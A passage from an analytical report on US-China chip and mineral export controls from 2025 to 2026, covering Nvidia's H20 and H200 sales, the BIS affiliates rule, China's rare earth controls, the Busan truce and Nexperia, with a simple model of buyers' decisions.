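The fear of tracking had a real basis, even if Beijing exaggerated it. In May, Democratic congressman Bill Foster proposed that Nvidia build tracking into its chips to prevent smuggling, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July called for export enforcement using "new and existing location verification features". The Daily Star's *China’s Nvidia pushback is only just beginning* attributes the summons of Nvidia to that plan, not to Lutnick.

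Washington normally has no way to take back a chip once it is running in a Chinese data centre, so a broken promise affects only future deliveries. If Washington could disable chips already in use, Chinese companies would need to trust it for as long as they owned them. But none of the American proposals showed that existing H20s had such a feature, and the first guidance to companies seems to have come just before the Action Plan. Concern about tracking therefore explains the summons better than it explains the initial pause in orders.

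Some buyers were also waiting for a better chip. On 11 August Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and suggested that he might allow a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, to go to China. Engadget cited a Reuters report that Nvidia was developing such a chip, with about half the computing power of its best Blackwell product. A company that expected this chip might sensibly delay an H20 order even if no one told it to. It is harder to establish whether Beijing itself was holding out for better chips. Trump's remark came too late to explain the July guidance, but officials may already have been hoping for a better offer.

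Beijing's behaviour in September is the best evidence against giving Lutnick's interview much weight. The Financial Times reported on 17 September that regulators had banned China's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, including the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had introduced alongside the H20's return. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) noted that Nvidia had designed the RTX Pro 6000D to comply with American controls. The Financial Times also reported that regulators had compared Chinese processors with those Nvidia could legally sell in China and judged the Chinese ones at least as good. By then the interview was two months old, and officials were extending the restrictions for reasons that had little to do with it.

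The commerce secretary's remark therefore explains a small share of the change. It probably made the July guidance somewhat harsher and may have brought the guidance forward by days or weeks. The internet regulator and the planning agency could cite it against the commerce and foreign ministries, and against companies that still wanted Nvidia's chips. It cannot explain the guidance from September 2024, and it explains very little of the September 2025 ban. Without the remark, Nvidia might have sold some H20s in August and then faced much the same restrictions by the autumn.

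Beijing continued this policy into 2026. In May, while Huang was visiting China with Trump, Chinese customs added an Nvidia gaming chip to its list of banned goods. Ars Technica's *China banned RTX 5090D V2 while Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was visiting* (2026) attributed the ban to Beijing's support for Huawei and Cambricon and its determination to keep out chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules.

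## The affiliates rule, the rare earth controls and the Busan truce, September to November 2025

In September 2025, while Chinese regulators were steering companies away from Nvidia's chips, the trade talks were going fairly well. Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the negotiator Li Chenggang in Madrid on 14 September. They outlined a deal to let American investors take control of TikTok's US business and appeared to agree to avoid further escalation, according to *Hall of Mirrors*, published by the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank. Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 19 September. BIS issued the affiliates rule ten days later.

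### How the rule counts ownership

Until then, an exporter mostly had to check whether the Entity List named its customer. Under the new rule, a company automatically faces the same restrictions if listed firms own at least half of it. The law firm Paul, Weiss explained that direct and indirect stakes both count and BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners.

Suppose listed firm A owns 30 percent of Company X, listed firm B owns 20 percent, and unlisted investors own the rest. Neither A nor B controls X, but together they own 50 percent, so the affiliates rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send X goods subject to American export rules. If X then buys half of a factory in Malaysia, the rule covers the factory too, even though A and B's combined economic share of it is only a quarter (0.5 × 0.5). If B sells a 1 percent stake in X, the total drops to 49 percent and the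 automatic restriction no longer applies to X or the factory. Their suppliers would still have to make extra checks, because BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) presented the change as closing a loophole for unnamed subsidiaries. In the New York Times article *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths*, Christopher Padilla, an export control official under President George W. Bush, agreed that the loophole needed closing and pointed out that other American sanctions lists already worked this way. Some technology executives complained to the newspaper that the ownership checks were onerous or impossible.

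The rule took effect immediately, with exceptions of up to 60 days for some transactions. WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, estimated that the rule raised the number of China-related parties under Entity List restrictions from about 1,300 to more than 20,000. The estimate does not show how much trade the rule stopped, because many of those companies may never have bought controlled American goods.

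### Whether anyone had promised to wait

On 12 October MOFCOM complained that in the 20 days after Madrid the United States had introduced "a string of new restrictive measures". It cited new listings of Chinese companies, Washington's refusal to drop planned port fees on Chinese ships, and the affiliates rule, which it said affected thousands of firms. It said these actions had harmed the atmosphere of the talks.

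American officials answered that they had never promised to hold back export controls. Greer told CNBC that the Chinese were using other events "as a pretext" for seeking economic control of the world. Beijing had also added restrictions after Madrid. It blacklisted several American drone companies in the same weeks, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China's New Rare-Earth Controls Send Shockwaves Through Global Supply Chains*.

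The American denial may be too simple. In a Brookings Institution collection that opens with an essay by Chan, Mira Rapp-Hooper writes that in June the Trump administration promised China an "indefinite pause on new technology export controls." If she is right, Beijing had some reason to feel cheated. But neither government has published such a promise, and a pause on new controls might not cover a change to how an existing list works.

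Poor coordination in Washington is another plausible explanation. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that the Commerce Department had described the rule to colleagues as fixing a loophole, and that officials at the Treasury and elsewhere were surprised by its eventual impact. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was also the chief negotiator. Pauly's warning about spoilers applies here, because China could believe what Bessent said in Madrid and still doubt that he could restrain another department.

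### What China announced on 9 October

China placed controls much broader than the rule, possibly in reply to it. In six announcements, MOFCOM placed new controls on rare earth materials, equipment and technology, on lithium batteries and on superhard materials, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It added five rare earths to the seven under licence since April. Caixin's *China's Latest Rare Earth Clampdown Will Hit Foreign Defense, Chip Firms Hard* (2025) names holmium, erbium and thulium among them.

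The most ambitious measure was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which applied to goods made outside China. From 1 December, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to ship certain products from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. The products were magnets, parts and modules containing such magnets, and sputtering targets, the blocks of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films. The rare earths that counted towards the threshold were the seven metals China had placed under control in April. A motor assembly worth $500 would reach the threshold with 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets.

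From 1 December, foreign products made with Chinese rare earth technology would also need a licence, whatever their value. The requirement applied immediately to Chinese-made items that a foreign company wanted to re-export. Each seller had to give the next buyer a written declaration of the Chinese content, so that the obligation would follow the material through the supply chain.

MOFCOM would in principle refuse applications involving foreign military users, companies on its own control lists, or subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with at least 256 layers, and on goods for AI research with potential military uses. These categories cover the most advanced chips, including those Washington would not let China buy.

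Much of this came from American practice. Geopolitechs likened the 0.1 percent test to American rules on foreign goods containing controlled US parts, and the technology test to the rule that BIS had used to cut Huawei off from foreign chip factories. Another Geopolitechs article, *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, records that MOFCOM had never before used its power to regulate such trade outside China. MOFCOM pointed out that the American control list had more than 3,000 items, while China's had about 900, and that the lowest American content threshold was zero. Mayer Brown still saw a difference, because the Chinese rules covered a wide range of commercial goods regardless of their security uses.

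### A reply, or a plan waiting for an occasion

Experts told The New York Times that officials had probably developed the controls well in advance (*China Got Trump's Attention but Renewed a Risky Game of Chicken*, 2025). Ten days is little time to write six sets of export rules, and most of those days fell during China's National Day holiday. MOFCOM's own account supports this view, since the ministry said it had thoroughly assessed the effects on supply chains and notified other governments before the announcement. The regulations that allowed it to control foreign-made goods had been in force since December 2024.

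A ministry spokesman said Beijing issued the rare earth controls in response to both the diversion of Chinese materials and the US affiliates rule, according to Mayer Brown. Chinese analysts told the New York Times that the affiliates rule had surprised Beijing, which blamed it on hawkish US officials and wanted Trump to notice the consequences. Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University in Shanghai, said it was as if the Americans had "slapped you on your face" ten days after the leaders' call.

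China had other reasons to act at that time. A Communist Party meeting on the next five-year plan was approaching, and so was Xi's expected meeting with Trump, where a new threat would be useful. A Sinica Podcast commentary published on the day of the announcement drew on meetings in Beijing in September, before the affiliates rule. It reported that Chinese officials already thought their tough response to the April tariffs had worked.

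Drafters could have copied the half-ownership clause in Notice 61 from older American sanctions at any time, so it does not prove that they changed the text after 29 September. The most likely explanation is that Beijing had most of the rules ready and that the affiliates rule determined when it released them, and perhaps how many it released at once. Without the American rule, Beijing would probably have kept them for a later dispute. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese anger than its timing suggests, but it does show how well Beijing had prepared since 2023, when its first mineral controls covered only gallium and germanium.

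### Threats in public and talks in private

On 10 October Trump threatened export controls on critical software and an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, both from 1 November. He also hinted he might cancel the meeting with Xi, according to NTD's *China's Rare Earth Export Controls Aim to Damage Global Economy*.

MOFCOM's answer two days later was firmer in tone than in substance. It said that China did not want a trade war but was not afraid of one. It also said that its controls were not export bans, that all compliant applications for civilian use could get approval, and that it was considering general licences, which cover many shipments at once. *Beijing calls for talks with Washington*, published in the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, interpreted the statement as an invitation to talks. American analysts quoted by the New York Times thought the ministry had realised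 that it might have gone too far.

Greer complained on 12 October that nobody in Beijing was answering the phone. MOFCOM replied on 14 October that working-level officials had met the day before (Pekingnology, *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*). MOFCOM also said that it had told Washington about the controls in advance and that the Americans could not ask for talks while making threats (RTHK, *China informed US about rare earth measures*, 2025).

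At a joint press conference on 15 October, Greer called the Chinese rules a "global supply-chain power grab". He held up the Geneva agreement and said Washington had lowered its tariffs in exchange for rare earths, though rare earths do not appear in its text. Bessent said American car companies had reported a slowdown in magnet supplies, which Chinese officials had blamed on the holiday. "They can't be trusted," he said, according to Axios' *Bessent says China "can't be trusted" as trade fight escalates* (2025). He also told reporters he was optimistic about calming the dispute and suggested a tariff truce longer than the usual 90 days if China dropped its plan, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025).

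Bessent was even ruder about Li Chenggang, his counterpart in Madrid. The Edge Singapore reported that he called Li "unhinged" and suggested that Li had "gone rogue". These insults were at least as harsh as Lutnick's remark about addiction in July. Yet the two governments held their next round of talks in Kuala Lumpur ten days later, which is some evidence that insults matter less when both sides want an agreement.

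China went into those talks reluctant to ease its controls, according to sources cited by Fortune (2025), while some people on Wall Street thought Beijing had overestimated its leverage. On 26 October Bessent said the 100 percent tariff was "effectively off the table", along with China's new restrictions, as Ma (2025) reported. Trump and Xi met for about 100 minutes in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Bessent, rather than BIS, announced the suspension of the BIS rule in a television interview that day, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025).

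### Two versions of the truce

The two governments published separate accounts of the truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists commitments, most of them Chinese. MOFCOM's statement pairs American steps with Chinese ones.

| Subject | White House, 1 November | MOFCOM, 30 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliates rule | US suspends it for one year from 10 November 2025 | US suspends it for one year |
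| Chinese controls of 9 October | China suspends them worldwide; no period given | China suspends them for one year and will "study and refine specific plans" |
| Older mineral controls | China issues general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, a "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023 | No mention |
| Tariffs | US cuts 10 points and keeps a further increase suspended until 10 November 2026 | Same cut, and the 24-point increase suspended for another year; China adjusts its countermeasures |
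| Port fees | US suspends its measures for one year; China removes its own | Each side suspends its measures for one year |
| Chinese investigations of US chip companies | China ends them | Only "individual cases involving relevant enterprises" |
| Soybeans | 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year to 2028 | Expanded farm trade; no quantities |
| TikTok | No mention | China will "properly resolve" the issues |

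The accounts agree on the central exchange, and both governments carried it out. BIS suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, after which the rule's licensing requirements would return automatically unless BIS extended the pause, according to Paul, Weiss (2025). BIS later moved the date to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). China suspended all six announcements of 9 October but left the legal framework in place, the law firm Pillsbury (2025) wrote. MOFCOM called the American pause an important step, Xinhua's *China says US pause on 50% ownership rule vital step* (2025) reported.

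The White House and MOFCOM accounts differ most on the April mineral controls. If the White House was right, American manufacturers would soon be free of the licences that had troubled them since April, but MOFCOM had promised only to suspend the October measures. China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025) found that Beijing had not confirmed the general licences and that the April controls remained in force.

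Events since then have matched China's account of the truce more closely than the White House's. A year after Busan, American rare earth imports were still nearly 75 percent below their level before the restrictions, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis summarised in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). The analysts, Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin, blame selective Chinese controls that hit the United States and Japan hardest. The shortfall doesn't prove that China broke a promise, because China may never have made the one that the White House described. The Geneva agreement had run into much the same problem. This time, though, each side named the measures it was suspending, and that part of the truce held.

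### Nexperia

The White House list also included a promise about Nexperia, a Dutch company that mass-produces simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese firm that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. BIS had not named Nexperia, so the listing did not restrict sales to it until BIS issued the affiliates rule.

On 30 September, the day after BIS announced the rule, the Dutch economy minister took emergency powers over Nexperia. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), he used a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before, and his order barred changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited serious failings in how the company was run and the risk of losing important technology from Europe.

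MOFCOM blamed Washington and argued that Dutch court records proved the affiliates rule had harmed a Chinese company abroad, according to Trivium China (2025). The timing makes some connection between the rule and the Dutch action likely, but the Dutch government's stated reasons concern the company's management. Dutch officials very likely knew about those problems before the rule was issued, and the rule may have added urgency to a case they were already pursuing.

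Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's facilities in China. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan that assembles and tests its chips (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). The European car makers' association warned of shortages (Hoefnagel, *Government intervention at Nexperia leads to concerns over chip shortages*, 2025). A European car factory that had never dealt with a company on the Entity List could therefore run short of cheap chips because of a dispute over who might sell American technology to Chinese firms.

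After Busan, China began to allow exports of the chips. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, citing Chinese goodwill, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The dispute over control of Nexperia continued beyond the truce's first year, and in November 2026 an Amsterdam court placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

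### Security rules as bargaining chips

At Busan, Washington suspended the affiliates rule and Beijing suspended rare earth controls. Washington had justified its rule on grounds of national security, and Beijing had cited world peace and non-proliferation. Neither government explained what had changed about the danger it had cited. Padilla, who had thought the affiliates rule sensible, told the New York Times, "Export controls have now become a tradable item in the relationship."

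Washington had made a similar trade in London in June, but the controls it gave up then had never seemed intended to last, as Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* observed. By contrast, BIS had presented the affiliates rule as a lasting fix to the Entity List, and experts outside the government agreed that the gap was real, yet the administration gave up the rule after six weeks. The United States kept the Entity List itself and its limits on advanced chips, so it traded away an extension of its controls rather than their core.

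Some analysts think the exchange made relations safer. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, argue that the truce rested on each side recognizing how much economic harm the other could do. Zichen Wang, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told Domino Theory that Chinese rare earths and American chips now produced "mutual deterrence". Xu (2026), in *Managing Sino-American interdependence*, compares the situation with the Cold War, when the prospect of mutual destruction kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting directly.

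Each government has a finished set of rules that it can bring back if the other breaks its promise, which makes both promises more credible. Consistent with this, neither government revived its suspended rules in the first year. Kelly and Hirson also argue that the truce might not last, because each government fears the other's leverage and so has a reason to escape it, and whichever succeeds first will have less need to keep the truce. Bessent spoke of ending American dependence on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months, while China aims for self-reliance in key technologies under its new five-year plan.

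Other analysts thought the deal rewarded coercion. Chan wrote that the meeting had shown Beijing "it pays to push back" and that export controls on rare earths had now worked twice. In the same collection, Czin compared the result with January 2025, when China was buying American soybeans and had no comparable rare earth licensing. He argued that Washington had lowered tariffs and suspended a security rule to recover part of what it used to have, and had set a "pernicious precedent". He added that the one-year term would end around the midterm elections, when Trump would least want the deal to collapse. The Asia Society's *Trump and Xi Meet in Busan* predicted that Beijing would use the threat of reinstating the paused controls as leverage over Washington, making American tariff threats less credible.

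China's pressure had drawbacks for Beijing that this account tends to leave out. Yun Sun, of the Stimson Center in Washington, told the New York Times that "the Chinese miscalculated" and that people around the world saw the rules as an overreaction. The European Union's trade commissioner called for a joint response with the G7 group of rich democracies, and Kelly and Hirson think the episode revived that group's work on alternative mineral supplies. By November 2026 Washington had signed more than 40 agreements on critical minerals, though most were not legally binding. New mines and refineries take years to build, so Beijing got its concession well before new supplies could do it much harm.

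Both camps describe the same event, in which the threat of a rare earth shortage made Washington drop a new control. How worrying that is depends on what Beijing uses the threat for next. Chan thinks Beijing mainly wants to stop new American measures. The terms of the truce support his view, since China recovered roughly its position of 28 September, plus a tariff cut, but won no relief from the older chip controls. Even that limited aim would restrict Washington considerably. Trivium China concluded in October that Beijing wanted a full pause on hostile measures for as long as talks continued. Because Trump and Xi expected to meet again in 2026, such a pause would have required BIS to stop writing new rules on China for most of the following year.

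## The H200 offer that China did not take up, December 2025 to September 2026

The Busan truce did not change US limits on advanced AI chips, but Trump relaxed one of them less than six weeks later. On 8 December 2025 he announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. He said that he had told Xi, that Xi had responded positively, and that 25 percent would go to the US government. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Trump did not publicly ask China for anything in return. He said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

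The H200 scores about 15,800 on the performance measure that BIS uses, compared with 2,368 for the H20. In 2025, Chinese regulators had complained that Nvidia was selling China weak chips that were no better than Chinese ones. That complaint did not apply to the H200, so outsiders could use the offer as a rough test of whether quality had been the real objection.

### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, with no prior comment period. Exporters still need a licence to send an H200 to China, but officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial, provided that the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is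 below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | Performance score | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Within the January 2026 limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS seems to have drawn the limits around AMD's chip, which only just fits, while Blackwell is well outside them.

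To get the more favorable review, a seller must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and military users remain barred.

BIS also capped the total computing performance of each chip model that a seller can export to China and Macau at half the total it has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Because the cap counts past sales, it allows the most exports of chips that Americans have been buying for years. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales and therefore an allowance of zero, so the rule gave Nvidia no reason to create another chip like the H20.

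An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, inside the United States, to confirm that the chips are what the seller says they are. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to go from Taiwan to the United States and then back across the Pacific to China, instead of taking the simpler direct route.

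Washington collects its 25 percent through a tariff on chips that enter the United States for testing before they go to China. The BIS rule does not mention this payment. JD Supra describes a parallel action that imposes the tariff under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. The tariff avoids the legal problems of the 15 percent arrangement for the H20. In a securities filing of 26 August, Nvidia (2026) reported that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. The tariff therefore reduced Nvidia's profit on each chip, but it does not explain why Chinese companies bought so few.

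Other conditions reached further into Chinese companies' business. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must give BIS a list of the remote customers in China and several other countries. The seller must also verify that the buyer will not pass models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. A Chinese cloud company would therefore have to disclose its Chinese customers to an American agency and get permission to share its own models with new ones.

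The January rule was a better assurance than the promise Nvidia had received about the H20 in July 2025, because it was public, set numerical limits, and could be repealed only if BIS published another rule. But "case by case" review commits officials only to considering each application. BIS also kept the right to disqualify any testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", by a letter or a notice on its website. Shipments through that laboratory would then lose the more favorable review until the exporter found another laboratory. A Chinese buyer could therefore understand the rule and still be unable to predict whether its next order would arrive.

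### Objections in Congress

The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the sale before Trump announced it, after press reports that the administration was considering it. In a letter to Lutnick on 3 December, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they argued that the H200 could strengthen China's military, surveillance and censorship, and that Chinese buyers would compete for scarce chips with American start-ups, universities and national laboratories. They also pointed out that the Justice Department had indicted people in November for trying to smuggle the same chips to China. It is awkward for one department to prosecute a sale as a danger to the country while another prepares to license it, although smugglers avoid the checks on military users that a licence would impose.

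The senators also objected to how the decision was made. They wanted such decisions to come from a deliberate process based on evidence, not from "donor dinners at Mar-a-Lago" or private talks with Xi.

Some Republicans were also opposed. The day after the letter, senators from both parties introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would have barred the Commerce Department for 30 months from loosening its chip limits. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led by Republican Brian Mast, voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales.

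The January rule addresses some of these complaints. The supply certificate protects American customers. The ban on military users formally covers the most serious danger, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would find it hard to enforce because enforcement depends on what the buyer tells the seller about a data centre in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the change in a press release. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security," he said, adding that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

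Beijing could follow this argument too. Congress was one of the potential spoilers Pauly warns about. A committee vote of 42 to 2 suggested that a future president, or this one if he changed his mind, could find plenty of support for stopping the sales.

### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials responded to the announcement by calling an emergency meeting with the country's biggest technology companies to ask how many H200s they wanted. About a month later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*, officials told the companies to pause purchases while the government decided what to do. They then limited purchases to "special circumstances", which seemed to mean little more than university research laboratories.

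In the week that BIS issued its rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told import agents that the H200 could not enter the country. It also reported that officials had summoned technology companies and told them to buy the chip only when necessary. The government published none of these instructions, and it had handled the H20 the same way. Because "necessary" has no fixed meaning, a company that wanted H200s had to guess what its regulator would accept.

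The White House had noticed the resistance by then. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), a Bloomberg report from the day BIS posted the rule, notes that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. Sacks had supported selling China older chips to take business from Huawei, and he thought Beijing was refusing them because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

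Beijing then relaxed slightly at the end of January, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang was visiting China. According to Reuters, it gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware, however, reported that Huang returned empty-handed and confirmed that Beijing had not yet decided. The reports can both be right, because officials were still working out the conditions, and the companies could not place firm orders until they knew them. A supply-chain review later added another obstacle.

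### Counting licences and chips

Reports differ on when Washington licensed the H200 and how many chips the licences covered. Counting American licences, Chinese permissions and actual deliveries separately resolves much of the discrepancy.

In late February, a member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, how many H200s the department had approved for sale. "My understanding is that so far, none," he testified, as Tom's Hardware reported. But Nvidia told investors that same week that the government had approved small amounts for particular Chinese customers. Peters enforces the rules and does not issue licences, he gave his answer only as his understanding, and the first approvals may have been only days old. Nvidia's statement is the better evidence, since the company would have received the licences itself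 and could be sued for misleading its shareholders.

In both accounts, nobody had received any chips. Nvidia's forecast, published on 25 February, assumed no revenue from data centre computing in China.

By mid-May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, names Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among them. Reuters had reported in May that each company could buy up to 75,000 chips and that Nvidia had not yet delivered any. At that limit, ten companies could have bought 750,000 chips, far more than the "small amounts" Nvidia still described in its August filing, though the licences may have covered far fewer.

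The first deliveries came in early summer. Kessler disclosed in mid-July that they had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia confirmed in its August filing that it had made "a fraction of the allowed shipments", which brought in less than 1 percent of its $89 billion data centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July. Nvidia blamed the Chinese government for restricting sales. It had also written off $0.4 billion because demand for the H200 had weakened. This was much less than the $4.5 billion it lost on the H20 in 2025, perhaps because it had committed to far less stock this time.

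In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives the same total. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) had noted that the company was again forecasting no data centre computing revenue from China for that quarter. These sales were still only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in those three months.

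In early 2026, the reported price for Chinese buyers was about $27,000 per H200, so $2.4 billion would buy roughly 89,000 chips. AsiaOne reports that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months, which is broadly consistent with that estimate if most of the ten licensed companies received similar amounts.

*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, about five times everything Nvidia had reported selling to China under the licences. They should also have needed licences to reach Hong Kong, because American rules treat it as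 part of China. Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold, or the sources may have been wrong about the number. The report is better evidence that Beijing was holding chips back than of how many there were.

| Period | American licences | Chinese position | Deliveries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Trump announces the policy | Officials ask companies about demand | None |
| January 2026 | BIS rule takes effect | Customs stop; purchases only when necessary; conditional approvals at the end of the month | None |
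| February | First approvals, for small amounts | Conditions unsettled | None |
| May | About ten companies cleared | Orders held back | None by mid-May |
| Quarter to 26 July | Licences in force | Sales restricted | First chips, worth less than $0.9 billion |
| Quarter to 25 October | Licences in force | Several companies get about 10,000 each | $2.4 billion |

Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Caixin thought the new management was noticeably more cautious about China, so the Chinese government may not have been the only cause of the halt.

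### The buyer's decision

A simple calculation shows why a company, or a government deciding for its companies, might turn down a chip that is better than anything it can get at home. Suppose that foreign chips are worth V to the buyer if the supply lasts. If Washington cuts the supply off, the buyer instead loses L, because it has trained its engineers on Nvidia's software and planned its data centres around chips that will not come. Domestic chips are worth a smaller amount, W, but the buyer can be sure of getting them. If p is the chance that the foreign supply lasts, buying foreign chips pays only when

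pV − (1 − p)L > W,

which is the same as

p > (W + L) / (V + L).

With V = 10, L = 10 and W = 4, the buyer needs p to be above 14/20, or 0.7. At p = 0.6, the foreign chips are worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, half as much as the domestic ones.

Suppose Washington offers a better chip, worth 12 instead of 10, and the buyer still puts p at 0.6. The value of the foreign option rises to 7.2 − 4 = 3.2, and the buyer still refuses. A weaker chip worth 8 would be a good purchase if the buyer were 90 percent sure of the supply, because 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. So a buyer can sensibly accept an inferior chip from a reliable seller and reject a superior one from a seller that changes its mind every few months.

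| Situation | V | L | W | Lowest p at which buying pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.70 |
| Better foreign chip | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0.58 |
| Better foreign chip, and the buyer builds more around it | 14 | 14 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Better domestic chip | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0.85 |
| Buyer that can switch back cheaply | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

Improving the chip lowers the required p, but by less if the buyer comes to depend on it more heavily. Progress by Huawei raises the required p even if American policy stays the same. The last row may explain some of the purchases that Beijing allowed. A company that keeps most of its work on domestic chips and uses 10,000 H200s for one demanding project doesn't lose much if no more arrive.

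Industrial policy could also explain why China refused the H200, so none of this proves that distrust was the reason. Suppose the Chinese government counts an extra benefit S each time a company buys domestic chips, because Huawei and Cambricon earn money to spend on research and Chinese programmers find and fix the faults in their software. The government then compares the foreign option with W + S. If S = 7, the domestic option is worth 11, and the government will refuse a foreign chip worth 10 even if it trusts Washington completely (p = 1).

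Companies do not count S, since most of that benefit goes to others. This matters for interpreting 2026, when companies and the government wanted different things. Reuters reported in November that Beijing was withholding approval despite demand from technology firms. The firms had lived through the H20 licence requirement and knew how quickly Washington could stop a delivery, yet they still wanted the chips. If the companies and the government estimated p similarly, S accounts for their disagreement. The government may also have been more pessimistic than the companies about American policy, or more worried about the effect of a cut-off on the whole country.

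### Distrust or industrial policy

China's past behaviour suggests that industrial policy was the main reason it stopped the H200 at the border. Buyers who expect a cut-off have good reason to order as many chips as they can beforehand. Chinese companies did this in 2023, and Beijing let them. If distrust had been the whole explanation in 2026, Beijing would probably have encouraged another rush, but it told companies to buy only when necessary. The exception for special circumstances, the conditional approvals and the small batches that followed all look like an attempt to fill gaps in domestic supply without taking customers from Chinese chipmakers.

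Chip quality was a weaker reason for Beijing's resistance. Beijing resisted the H200 in much the same way as the H20, even though the H200 scores nearly seven times as high.

Distrust is still part of the explanation, partly because it helped create the industrial policy. Each American control since the ZTE ban had given Chinese officials a stronger reason to fund it. In the calculation, a government that expects Washington to cut off supply one day will put a higher value on S today. This makes it hard to say how much of China's refusal came from ambition and how much from fear. A stable American policy might have reduced the fear over several years, but it would have done little to raise Nvidia's sales in 2026.

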